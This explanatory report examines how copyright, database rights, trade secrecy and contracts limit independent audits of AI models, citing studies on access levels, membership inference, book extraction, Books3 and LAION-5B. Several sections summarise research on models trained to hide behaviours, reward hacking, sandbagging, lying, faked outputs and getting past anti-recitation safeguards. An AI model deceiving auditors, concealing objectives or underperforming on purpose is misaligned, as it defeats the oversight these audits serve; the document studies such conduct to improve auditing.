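# How data property regimes shape independent researchers' ability to audit AI models

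## What do independent auditors need, and which legal rights cover it?

An AI audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of an AI system or the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as a qualified party examining an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets some standard. Developers also audit themselves, but *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that outsiders do not regard those audits as credible or independent.

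An independent auditor is a person or body outside the developer, such as an academic, a nonprofit or an evaluation firm. But *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish them without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. It also requires that they can repeat their tests and keep testing over time.

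To build an AI model, a developer gathers training data, such as text or images. A training procedure uses this data to adjust the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model behaves. An outside auditor may want to examine the data, the model or both, but in most cases someone else controls each of them. "Data property" is a loose name for the rights and controls over both. How much they hinder an auditor depends on what the auditor needs to do.

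### Three kinds of audit

A dataset audit examines the training data itself. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, audited DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. CommonPool's makers publish a table of web addresses, captions and technical details instead of the images, plus a script that downloads each image from the site that hosts it, so anyone who wants to examine the images has to copy them first. In April 2025 the auditors ran the script on a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the collection. They stored the images on a secure server, extracted the text in them with character-recognition software, and ran a detector for personal information over the text and captions. They then checked the flagged items by hand because many were false positives. They found images of credit cards, passports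 and birth certificates, and estimated that the full collection contains at least 136,000 images of résumés. In the published paper they redacted the images and reworded the captions so that nobody could search for the originals.

That one audit involved copying, storing, analysing and publishing extracts. Auditors also need to share their copy of the data so that others can check the findings exactly. In the sample, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so a colleague who ran the same script a year later would get a somewhat different dataset.

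In a behaviour audit, the auditor tests what a model does by sending it inputs, recording the outputs and looking for a pattern, such as worse answers for one group of users. The methods are older than chatbots. *Tackling the Algorithmic Control Crisis* (Bodo, Helberger and colleagues, 2017) described how researchers studied search engines and news feeds by querying their public interfaces automatically, building software that imitated users, and recruiting volunteers who let researchers record what they saw. A behaviour audit involves opening an account (and accepting its terms), querying in bulk, storing the outputs and publishing examples.

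Behaviour audits differ in how much of the model the auditor can see. Black-box access means only sending inputs and seeing outputs. White-box access means inspecting the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the model computes while producing an answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) treats access as a scale with steps in between, such as seeing the probability the model gave to each word. With white-box access, the auditor either takes a copy of the weights or works on the developer's machines, so copying and storing become relevant again.

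The remaining kind of audit, which can be called a memorisation audit, checks what a model learned from particular data. An auditor may want to know whether a model can reproduce a novel, whether it retains somebody's home address, or whether a test's questions leaked into its training data, which would make a high score on that test mean little. One method is to prompt the model with the opening of a text and see whether it continues word for word. Another is membership inference, a statistical test of whether a given item was in the training data, for instance by comparing how well the model predicts that item with how well it predicts similar texts. Hong and colleagues review an earlier study that extracted more than a thousand training examples from image generators.

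A memorisation audit can involve nearly everything an auditor might need to do. The auditor needs a copy of the suspect work for comparison, has to query the model many times (perhaps with access to its output probabilities), and has to publish some of the matching text to convince readers. When outsiders can't see the training data, they often can't trace a model's behaviour back to its source. Google's word2vec, an early language tool trained on news articles, reproduced the gender biases of its sources. Researchers could inspect the model but not the articles, which made the causes of the bias hard to identify.

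### Five sources of control

Copyright gives authors, or the publishers who acquired their rights, control over the copying of original texts, images and recordings. Kretschmer, Margoni and Oruç (2024) point out in *Copyright Law and the Lifecycle of Machine Learning Models* that copyright does not protect data and information as such, but does cover almost everything that goes into a training corpus. They add that even a temporary or partial digital copy can infringe.

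The European database right, also called the sui generis right, protects whoever made a substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. It restricts taking or reusing substantial amounts of those contents, even if every entry is a bare fact. It lasts 15 years, and new substantial investment can renew it.

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The holder can sue people who wrongfully obtain or disclose the information, but not someone who works it out independently. Developers cite trade secrets and privacy when they decline to open their models to auditors.

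A contract binds only the people who agree to it, but anyone who opens an account with an online service agrees to its terms. Kretschmer and colleagues examined the September 2023 version of Airbnb's terms of service, which banned scraping (automated collection of data from a website), bots and reverse engineering. Deeper access to an AI model usually comes with an individually negotiated agreement whose terms outsiders rarely see. Brundage and colleagues note that under such an agreement the developer can substantially influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

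Anti-circumvention laws, such as Section 1201 of US copyright law, forbid bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. A robots.txt file, which lists where automated crawlers may go on a website, is not a technical lock because it works only if the crawler complies. Some sites also enforce their restrictions with software, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright describes.

### Control without ownership

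None of this amounts to ownership of data. *No One Owns Data* (2019) concludes that existing law recognises no property rights in data and that future law should not create any. Copyright has never covered facts or ideas. *Data Property* (Hugenholtz, 2017) quotes the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who considered knowledge and ideas, once communicated to others, "free as the air to common use". Dutch and Belgian property law also exclude digital data, because they recognise ownership only of physical objects and certain legal claims.

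Kretschmer and colleagues use Airbnb as a case study of research with scraped data. Nobody owns the facts in a listing, such as the flat's price, its location and the number of guests it takes, but copyright may protect the photographs and the host's description. A database right may also cover the whole set of listings, if the platform's investment qualifies. The terms of service forbid automated collection, websites often block an IP address that sends too many requests, and Airbnb opens its official data interface only to developers and some groups of users. A researcher who wants only the prices still faces most of these restrictions.

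The difference between property and control of access matters a lot to auditors. A property right binds everyone, including people who never dealt with the owner, so legislators attach exceptions to it, some of which no contract can override. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers, however, needs no special right to refuse a request and can simply not answer. Copyright exceptions permit certain copying but do not oblige anyone to provide the material to be copied.

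Users can even be worse off when no property right covers the data. In a 2015 case about the airline Ryanair, the EU's Court of Justice accepted terms of use that would have breached the limits built into the database right if that right had applied.

In 2017 the European Commission considered something closer to ownership, a "data producer's right" in machine-generated data that would be enforceable against anyone. By Hugenholtz's summary, supporters argued that contracts, trade secrecy and technical locks give a company control in practice but no claim against third parties, so a market in data would not develop. Hugenholtz thought the proposal a very bad idea, partly because it would restrict scientific freedom, and cited an economist who found no evidence that incentives to produce data were too weak.

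The legal scholar Herbert Zech, whose work the Commission seems to have drawn on, proposed a version of the right that would have covered statistical analysis of the data. This would have mattered to auditors, because much auditing is statistical analysis and a model's logs are machine-generated. The Data Act, which the European Union adopted later, took the opposite approach. According to its preamble, it should not be interpreted as giving data holders any new right to use data.

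China is the main exception. Instead of exclusive ownership, a 2022 policy document set up separate rights to hold data, to process and use data, and to commercialise data products. According to China IPR (2026), three registration systems for such rights are taking shape. In July 2026 the National Data Administration released trial rules for one of them, which USITO's *NDA released the Guidelines for Data Property Rights Registration (Trial)* summarises. By contrast, according to Ji's *The Legal Construction of Data Property Rights*, the European Union rejects property in data, while companies in the United States gain de facto ownership through contracts and trade secrecy.

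### Privacy and security law

Two other bodies of law restrict auditors, though neither is a property regime. The first is data protection law, which covers information about identifiable people, whoever holds it. *Arguments Against Data Ownership*, from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, treats it as separate from ownership. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies even to personal information that is already public, so an auditor who downloads a scraped dataset to look for privacy violations is handling the same personal data as the people who compiled it. Bodo and colleagues faced a similar problem when they planned to have 1,600 volunteers install a browser plug-in that recorded what websites showed them. They found that the main technical obstacle was deciding what not to record, because they had to filter out passwords, card details, private letters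 and data about people who had never consented.

Security law includes the computer-misuse statutes, which punish unauthorised access to a system whether or not anyone owns the data inside. Developers also withhold some details of how criminals might misuse a model, for the largely non-commercial reason that publishing them would help the criminals.

### Who controls what

The property-like controls fall to different people depending on what the auditor wants.

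| What the auditor wants | Who usually controls it | Main source of control | What the auditor would do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual texts and images | Authors, photographers, publishers | Copyright | Copy, store, quote |
| A dataset as a collection | The dataset's maker | Database right (in Europe, if the investment qualifies), licence | Extract large parts, share with colleagues |
| The website or archive that holds the material | The site's operator | Terms of use, technical locks | Scrape, download |
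| A developer's own training data | The developer holds the copy; authors and publishers hold rights in the works | Trade secrecy and contract, with copyright underneath | Search, sample, run statistics |
| A model behind a public interface | The developer | Terms of use | Query, store outputs |
| Weights and internal activations | The developer, unless it has released them | Trade secrecy; a licence if released | Inspect, copy |
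| Logs and internal documentation | The developer | Trade secrecy, confidentiality agreements | Read, cite |

To audit a developer's own training data, an auditor may need both the developer's permission to access its servers and the copyright holders' permission to copy works stored there, such as novels. Permissions are also split for public datasets. CommonPool has a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use, but Hong and colleagues point out that it covers only the table of web addresses, not the images. CommonPool's makers had no rights in the images to license, and an auditor could not realistically contact the owners of 12.8 million images. Unless a copyright exception applies, auditors copy the images at their own risk.

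Publishers and developers also want different things from an audit. A publisher that suspects a developer of copying its books would like an auditor to find out, while the developer has good reason to avoid producing evidence for a lawsuit. But a developer that trained on unlicensed works benefits from a broad freedom to copy, which a publisher with an archive to sell may oppose. Kretschmer and colleagues expect that some rightsholders will want to license their archives to large AI firms, and will threaten to withdraw them from places where public-interest researchers could use them.

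## How much does an audit lose without training data or model internals?

When a developer keeps its training data and weights secret, auditors lose whatever they can't learn by querying the model. How much that is depends on what they are checking. Goyal and colleagues quantified part of this loss in November 2026. They ran the same audits many times while varying how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power was available.

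A neural network computes its answer in a series of layers. At the lowest level of access in these experiments, the auditor sees only the answer. The next level adds a measure of the model's confidence, and further levels add the hidden layers between input and output, starting from the output end. A small neural network, called the probe, serves as the auditor. It learns from examples with known answers and then judges new ones. A larger probe represents more computing power. Each combination of resources had 64 runs.

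In the paper, "data" means the queries, not training data. The auditor never saw the model's training data in any of the experiments, so they measure how much an audit loses without model internals but not how much it loses without training data.

### Fairness: queries matter more than internals

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap in 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into two classes, as a bank's model might approve or reject loan applications. The gap is the difference between the average outcomes of two groups:

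$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|$$

In the loan example, f(x) is 1 if the model approves application x and 0 if it rejects x. A is the applicant's group, and E is the average over that group.

Suppose a model approves 60% of one group and 50% of the other, so the true gap is 0.10. If an auditor submits 50 applications from each group, the estimated gap has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50 + 0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 0.10. That is as large as the gap itself, so the auditor can't distinguish the gap from zero. With 5,000 applications per group, the standard error falls to about 0.01, and the auditor could detect even a gap of 0.03. Reading the weights would help this auditor little, because the gap is a property of the model's outputs.

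The experiments are consistent with this. The simulated auditor had between 4 and 100 queries, so at most 50 per group. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error of the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10, while more access to the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Terms of use that ban automated queries can therefore harm this kind of audit more than secret weights do.

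### Faked answers: outputs alone reveal nothing

A fairness audit by query relies on the developer to pass on the model's real answers. In the second task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor would notice if the developer didn't. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated a dishonest developer who sometimes reports the model's response to a different input. To make the swap hard to spot, they chose a similar input that got the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

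The probe was scored by AUROC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen faked answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a "yes" alone doesn't show what input produced it.

Averaged over the other resources, the model's confidence score added 0.08 and the last hidden layer 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more queries hardly helped. Even with everything visible, the average was only about 0.69, so access to internals makes this kind of cheating detectable, but not reliably. A developer could in principle fake the internals too, although faking several layers consistently is harder than flipping one answer.

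### Lies: one layer gives most of the benefit

The third task used four openly released language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had answered whether simple statements were true (for example, that Bishkek is a city), and a hidden instruction had told them either to be truthful or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instruction, and had to say whether the reply was a lie. These are the average AUROC scores across the four models with the largest probe:

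| What the auditor sees | 100 example replies | 3,000 example replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text only | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| The above and one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| The above and five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

An auditor with 100 examples and access to one hidden layer did slightly better than an auditor with thirty times as many examples and no access to hidden layers. Access to deeper layers added little. In negotiations over trade secrets, a developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit by exposing the values of a single layer, which reveals far less than handing over the weights.

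The scores are higher than they would be in a real audit, because the probe was trained on labelled examples of the same kind of lie. Goyal and colleagues also tested the trained probes on other kinds of lies, such as a model denying that it knew the answer to a dangerous question. With full access and the most examples, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models deliberately chose wrong answers after a user announced a harmful purpose, the probes for two of the three models tested did no better than chance. More access sometimes made the results on new lies worse, possibly because the probe had overfitted to the lies in its training examples.

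Across the three tasks, the resources could partly replace one another. For Mistral's model, 3,000 examples with word probabilities (0.88) beat 100 examples with a hidden layer (0.85). The paper calls this an exchange rate and suggests that auditors who can't get internals could ask for more queries or computing power instead. But for faked answers, no number of queries made up for seeing only outputs.

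These results may not generalize. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five input features each, and a better audit method might do more with the same resources. The lie-detection results also varied between models. With a smaller probe and 3,000 examples, reply text alone gave 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, so a legal rule about access that works for one model may be too weak for another.

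### The argument over black-box audits

The experiments grew out of a debate already under way in 2024. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that nobody can try more than a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs, so black-box testers have to guess which ones will cause trouble. These testers can easily miss a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. They also can't separate the model from the filters around it. A developer that knows the tests can patch the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

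Casper and colleagues used the term "outside-the-box access" for information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its training data. They argued that full access to the weights can't replace this information. They also described an arrangement in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model but can't copy its weights. This would address much of the worry about leaks. In 2021, Google told EU lawmakers that there would always be better methods than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs, but Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

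*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more favourable case for black-box access, calling it the necessary minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence of how the system under audit would behave in practice. The same methods work on any model, regardless of its internals, and weaker access carries fewer risks. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being enough. They differ on how often an auditor needs more, which experiments can help settle.

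One experiment seems to support Casper and colleagues. In 2025 Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams had to find out what was wrong with a model. The model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the way it was scored during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found the objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, access to the weights and training data led to the discovery, and the team limited to black-box access failed. The game had few teams, and it can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues (2025), black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

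Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI developer Anthropic, then replaced the human teams with an AI agent to repeat the game thousands of times. They built 56 versions of an open language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as loyalty to a country or a habit of flattering users, and trained each version not to disclose its behaviour. The agent investigated each model with different tools and could make ten guesses about the behaviour.

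With ordinary chat, the agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. They used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, then had the model under audit continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose opening words the auditor had chosen. Every white-box tool did worse. One, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the altered model's replies described faults it didn't have, which sent the agent after false leads.

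This is a serious counterexample to the idea that more access always means a better audit, but it has qualifications. An ordinary chat window doesn't let a user choose the opening of the model's reply or make the model write the user's side, so an auditor limited to a public product may stay near 35.5%. The agent also used the white-box evidence badly. In one case the tool's output pointed to the formatting of programming contests, which was directly relevant to a model that cheated on coding tests, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might get more out of the same access. On the hardest models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

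None of the tools gave access to the training data, although one black-box tool recovered hints of it. One model in the collection praised everything that Anthropic researchers showed it and treated other people normally. When the agent had the model write user messages, the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, as the users in its training examples had. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. No white-box tool helped identify this behaviour.

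### Was a particular text in the training data?

In a memorisation audit, auditors need to establish what the training data contains, and they have to infer this from the model if they can't search the data directly.

The usual approach is membership inference. The auditor scores a text, for example by how well the model predicts it, and declares it part of the training data if the score is above some threshold. Models tend to predict text from their training data better, but they also predict clichés and standard legal notices well. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that the right threshold depends on the model and the kind of text, so a threshold that works on news articles may fail on poems.

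The true positive rate of such a test is the share of training texts that it correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 books, and the developer trained on 100 of them. A test that flags half of those 100 books and a tenth of the other 900 would produce 50 correct accusations and 90 false ones. A test can support an accusation about a single book only if its false positive rate is very low.

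Early tests on language models performed much worse than this. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried several attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that they barely beat random guessing in most settings. One reason is that developers train language models on enormous datasets and use each text only a few times, so a single text leaves little trace. Another is that the boundary between members and non-members is blurry, since a news story that was not in the training data may share most of its sentences with one that was.

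Duan and colleagues also explained why some earlier tests had appeared to work. Researchers had compared older texts from the training data with newer texts of the same kind. The tests could succeed by picking up differences between the two periods, which is much easier than detecting whether the model had seen a text.

The poor results could have been due simply to weak tests. In a stronger test, the tester trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without, and learns how the score differs between the two groups. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) did this on a scale that few auditors could afford, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. The strong test beat guessing, but in realistic training conditions its best AUROC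 was 0.699, and for the largest model it was 0.553.

Repeating the training data raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744 when Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it. But the strong test is hard for an outside auditor to run. To build good reference models, the auditor has to know the target's architecture and training setup and have similar training data, and developers keep these secret. Many of the tests that need less computation use the probability the model gave to each word, which a plain chat service doesn't show.

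A developer that wants to avoid detection can make membership tests less reliable by rewording its training texts. Ertan and colleagues ran nine such tests on models trained on texts they had reworded without changing the meaning. The tests' performance dropped sharply, even though the models had still absorbed the content. They concluded that membership inference alone is not enough to settle a copyright dispute. They also noted that in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a 2025 American case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and considered no technical analysis of the model.

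### Whole collections are easier to test than single texts

A weak signal becomes useful if the auditor can collect enough of it, just as 5,000 applicants in the loan example reveal far more about a bank's bias than one does. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of many passages and argued that membership inference does work on language models, but only when the auditor tests many documents together. This helps a newspaper with a large archive much more than a person who wants to know whether one web page about them went into the training data.

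A dataset test usually starts by assuming that the developer did not train the model on the dataset. This assumption is called the null hypothesis. The auditor calculates the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the assumption were true, and rejects the assumption if the p-value is below a limit set in advance. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) uses this rule in a test that needs only the model's outputs to detect whether a developer used a dataset for fine-tuning, which is additional training on a smaller collection. A high p-value means that the test found no good evidence that the developer used the dataset, but the developer may still have used it.

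This approach is attractive because the auditor can control the rate of false accusations. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports statistically significant detections for collections of paper abstracts and blog articles in a model's main training data. Both methods rely on watermarks, hidden statistical patterns in the wording of a text. Owners therefore have to mark their texts before a developer collects them, so the methods don't help with books and articles that developers have already used.

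Other tests work on unmarked text but usually need word probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) presents a version that works without them. The auditor fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect dataset and checks whether its outputs on the rest shift more than they normally would. The method worked on both commercial and open models, but the auditor still depends on the developer to let customers fine-tune its model.

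### Memorised books

The strongest evidence that a text was in the training data is the model reproducing it at length. A model that gave the correct next word (or piece of a word) 90% of the time would get 50 in a row right only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). A model that often reproduces long passages exactly has almost certainly memorised them.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models with public weights. The weights let them calculate the probability of each passage directly, without prompting the model repeatedly. The table shows how much of two books lies in passages that a model would reproduce word for word with at least the stated probability, given the preceding text. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta, the maker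 of the Llama models.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
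| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the larger collection that the 200 books came from, yet it had memorised essentially all of George Orwell's *1984*. A developer can therefore truthfully report a low average for a model that contains entire novels (whether those count as illegal copies is a matter for copyright law).

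To check that their measurements were not picking up chance matches, Cooper and colleagues also tested Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training had ended. They found nothing above their threshold except standard copyright notices and popular quotations, a much clearer result than the membership tests produced. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily a test could identify a text as training data and how easily the model would reproduce it, so the two methods seem to detect different things.

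If anything, exact matching undercounts extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) also counts passages that are a few small edits away from the original. In one example, the model had no measurable chance of reproducing the passage exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing it with at most five edits. Larger models generally carried a higher risk.

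In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered large parts of some books from models that four companies offered in 2025, without access to the weights and despite safeguards against reciting books. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8% of the text from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures aren't a ranking of the companies. Most of their experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less. They told the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing.

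Black-box access can produce striking evidence about training data, but this audit relied on earlier work with more open access. Ahmed and colleagues mostly tested books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, according to earlier measurements. Those measurements depended on public weights and on Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books whose contents researchers could examine.

The main weakness of this kind of evidence is that it can fail to show that a model was trained on a book. *Sandman Slim* is in Books3, and the Llama models in the table were trained on that collection. An auditor who had only the models would have found almost no trace of the novel and might have concluded that Meta never used it. Cooper and colleagues avoided that mistake only because they knew what was in the training data.

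## Does copyright liability discourage developers from opening their training data?

Cooper and colleagues could look up *Sandman Slim* in Books3 because someone had published the collection, and they knew to look there because Meta had named it. In February 2023, Meta's paper on the first Llama model listed Books3 among the training data. That July, Richard Kadrey and two other authors sued Meta, and their complaint quoted the paper. Many AI researchers conclude that it is safer for developers not to name their training data, because doing so shows copyright holders what to sue over.

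Copyright liability discourages disclosure only if copyright holders can't easily find out by other means that their work was used. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) compares a model with an online shop that copies product photographs from manufacturers' websites. A manufacturer can see its photographs in the shop, but a model may never reproduce a given work, which leaves the owner with little evidence of copying. Since membership inference is unreliable for single books, the developer's own statement is often the best evidence an outsider can get.

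Copyright claims can cost developers very large sums. Under US law, owners who choose statutory damages can normally recover at least $750 per infringed work. The roughly 197,000 books in Books3 could therefore cost a developer at least about $148 million if every book qualified, though many would not because their owners never registered them in time. Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic* for $1.5 billion.

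Secrecy didn't protect Anthropic in that case, because a court can order a company to hand over documents once a lawsuit is under way. But authors need some grounds to sue before that can happen, so secrecy still makes a lawsuit less likely. It doesn't reduce what a company has to pay if it loses.

### Books3

In 2020, Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3, a dataset containing the plain text of books from Bibliotik, a file-sharing site. He wanted people outside the big companies to have something comparable to Books1 and Books2, two collections that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3 but never described in detail. EleutherAI, then a volunteer research group, included Books3 in the Pile, a large public dataset for training language models, and explained in the accompanying paper where the books came from.

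Books3 had no usable catalogue. Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, extracted the ISBNs (the identification numbers printed in books) from the text and looked them up. In August 2023 he reported in *The Atlantic* that he had identified more than 170,000 titles, and the magazine later published a search page where authors could look for their own books. The site hosting Books3 removed it that August after a demand from the Rights Alliance, a Danish group that represents copyright holders. In October another group of authors sued over the collection, naming EleutherAI as a defendant alongside Meta, Microsoft and Bloomberg.

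Books3 was very useful to auditors because anyone with the file could check with certainty whether it contained a particular book. But Presser and EleutherAI, who had been open about it, lost their public dataset, and EleutherAI was sued. A company that had secretly trained on the same books would have avoided both problems, at least for a while.

Books3 is an extreme case because the books came from a pirate site. From an author's point of view, the takedown was copyright working as intended. But it made later audits harder, because researchers now have to get a copy from somewhere other than the original host. Copies do survive, since Cooper and colleagues used Books3 in 2025.

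Meta's next Llama paper described the training text only as a new mix of data from publicly available sources. The paper appeared less than two weeks after Kadrey sued Meta, so the lawsuit alone probably doesn't explain the vaguer description, although Meta may already have been worried about being sued.

### LAION-5B

In 2022, the German nonprofit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, with their captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION distributed links instead of images partly because of copyright, as David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory explained in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, an interview with Hendrix (2023).

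In September 2023, someone told Thiel that the dataset seemed to contain illegal images and that they had been unable to get anyone to act. Thiel couldn't download the images to check them, because the law forbids researchers to search for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), Thiel combined several methods that avoided doing so.

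Thiel mainly used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint with those of known abuse images and can recognise a picture even after small changes. He sent it only the links, and Microsoft's servers fetched the images. By default the service accepted about five queries a second, so checking the whole dataset would have taken 37 years. Thiel therefore started with the images that LAION's own software had rated most likely to be unsafe.

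MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that this produced 27 matches in one part of the dataset. Thiel passed the links to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff are allowed to view such images and could discard false matches. He then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones. Machine-learning software can represent each image as a list of numbers, with similar lists for images with similar content. LAION had published these lists with the dataset, so Thiel looked for the ones closest to those of the confirmed images and found hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.

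PhotoDNA can detect only images that have already been catalogued, so to find new abuse images, Thiel ran a classifier from the child-safety organisation Thorn in a temporary cloud environment and sent the highest-scoring links to the Canadian centre. He also compared exact file fingerprints in LAION's data with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The Stanford researchers never viewed any abuse images.

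They found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. About 30% of the links they checked were dead, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more. Thiel's gut feeling was that the true number could be two to five times as high.

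LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023, a day before Stanford published the report. LAION (2024) complained that it had first heard of the findings from a journalist, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable because security researchers usually warn the affected organisation first. But *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (Axios, 2023) reports that developers had been flagging some of the images in online forums since April.

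If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the old and new versions of the dataset. To hide them, LAION also removed millions of harmless or merely suspicious entries. It used 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and a list from Thiel to identify 2,236 links to remove, including Stanford's 1,008. In August 2024 it released the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. Users must state their affiliation and agree to conditions to download it.

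LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound and says the figure refutes claims that the dataset contained many thousands of such links. But the bound holds only for material the organisations already knew about. LAION also compared exact fingerprints, which no longer match if a single pixel of the image changes.

The audit led to a better dataset, and it was possible only because LAION had published the old one. Thiel suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders could not check their training data. LAION's openness led to eight months without its main dataset and a lot of bad publicity. LAION also had to defend a copyright lawsuit by the photographer Robert Kneschke. But child-protection law, not copyright, forced the withdrawal, so a developer that saw what happened to LAION would have had reasons to keep its data secret even if it owned every image.

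### What companies disclose

If the incentive argument is right, companies should disclose especially little about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Part of the latest fall is due to a harder test, since 55 of the questions were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before.

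Five of the questions cover the training data's properties: its size, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to rebuild it. Companies averaged 15% on these, the lowest score in any area. Eight of the 13 scored zero, and without IBM, which got full marks, the average would have been about 8%. Companies averaged 31% on the 12 questions about how they acquired their data. Only IBM named its licensed sources, although the press has reported many licensing deals. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which matters to auditors checking for leaked test questions.

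A selection of the scores gives an idea of what each company is willing to reveal:

| Company | Model design | Computing power | How it acquired data | Properties of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 75% | 22% | 92% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 75% | 44% | 17% | 20% |
| Meta | 75% | 22% | 33% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 38% | 26% | 31% | 15% |

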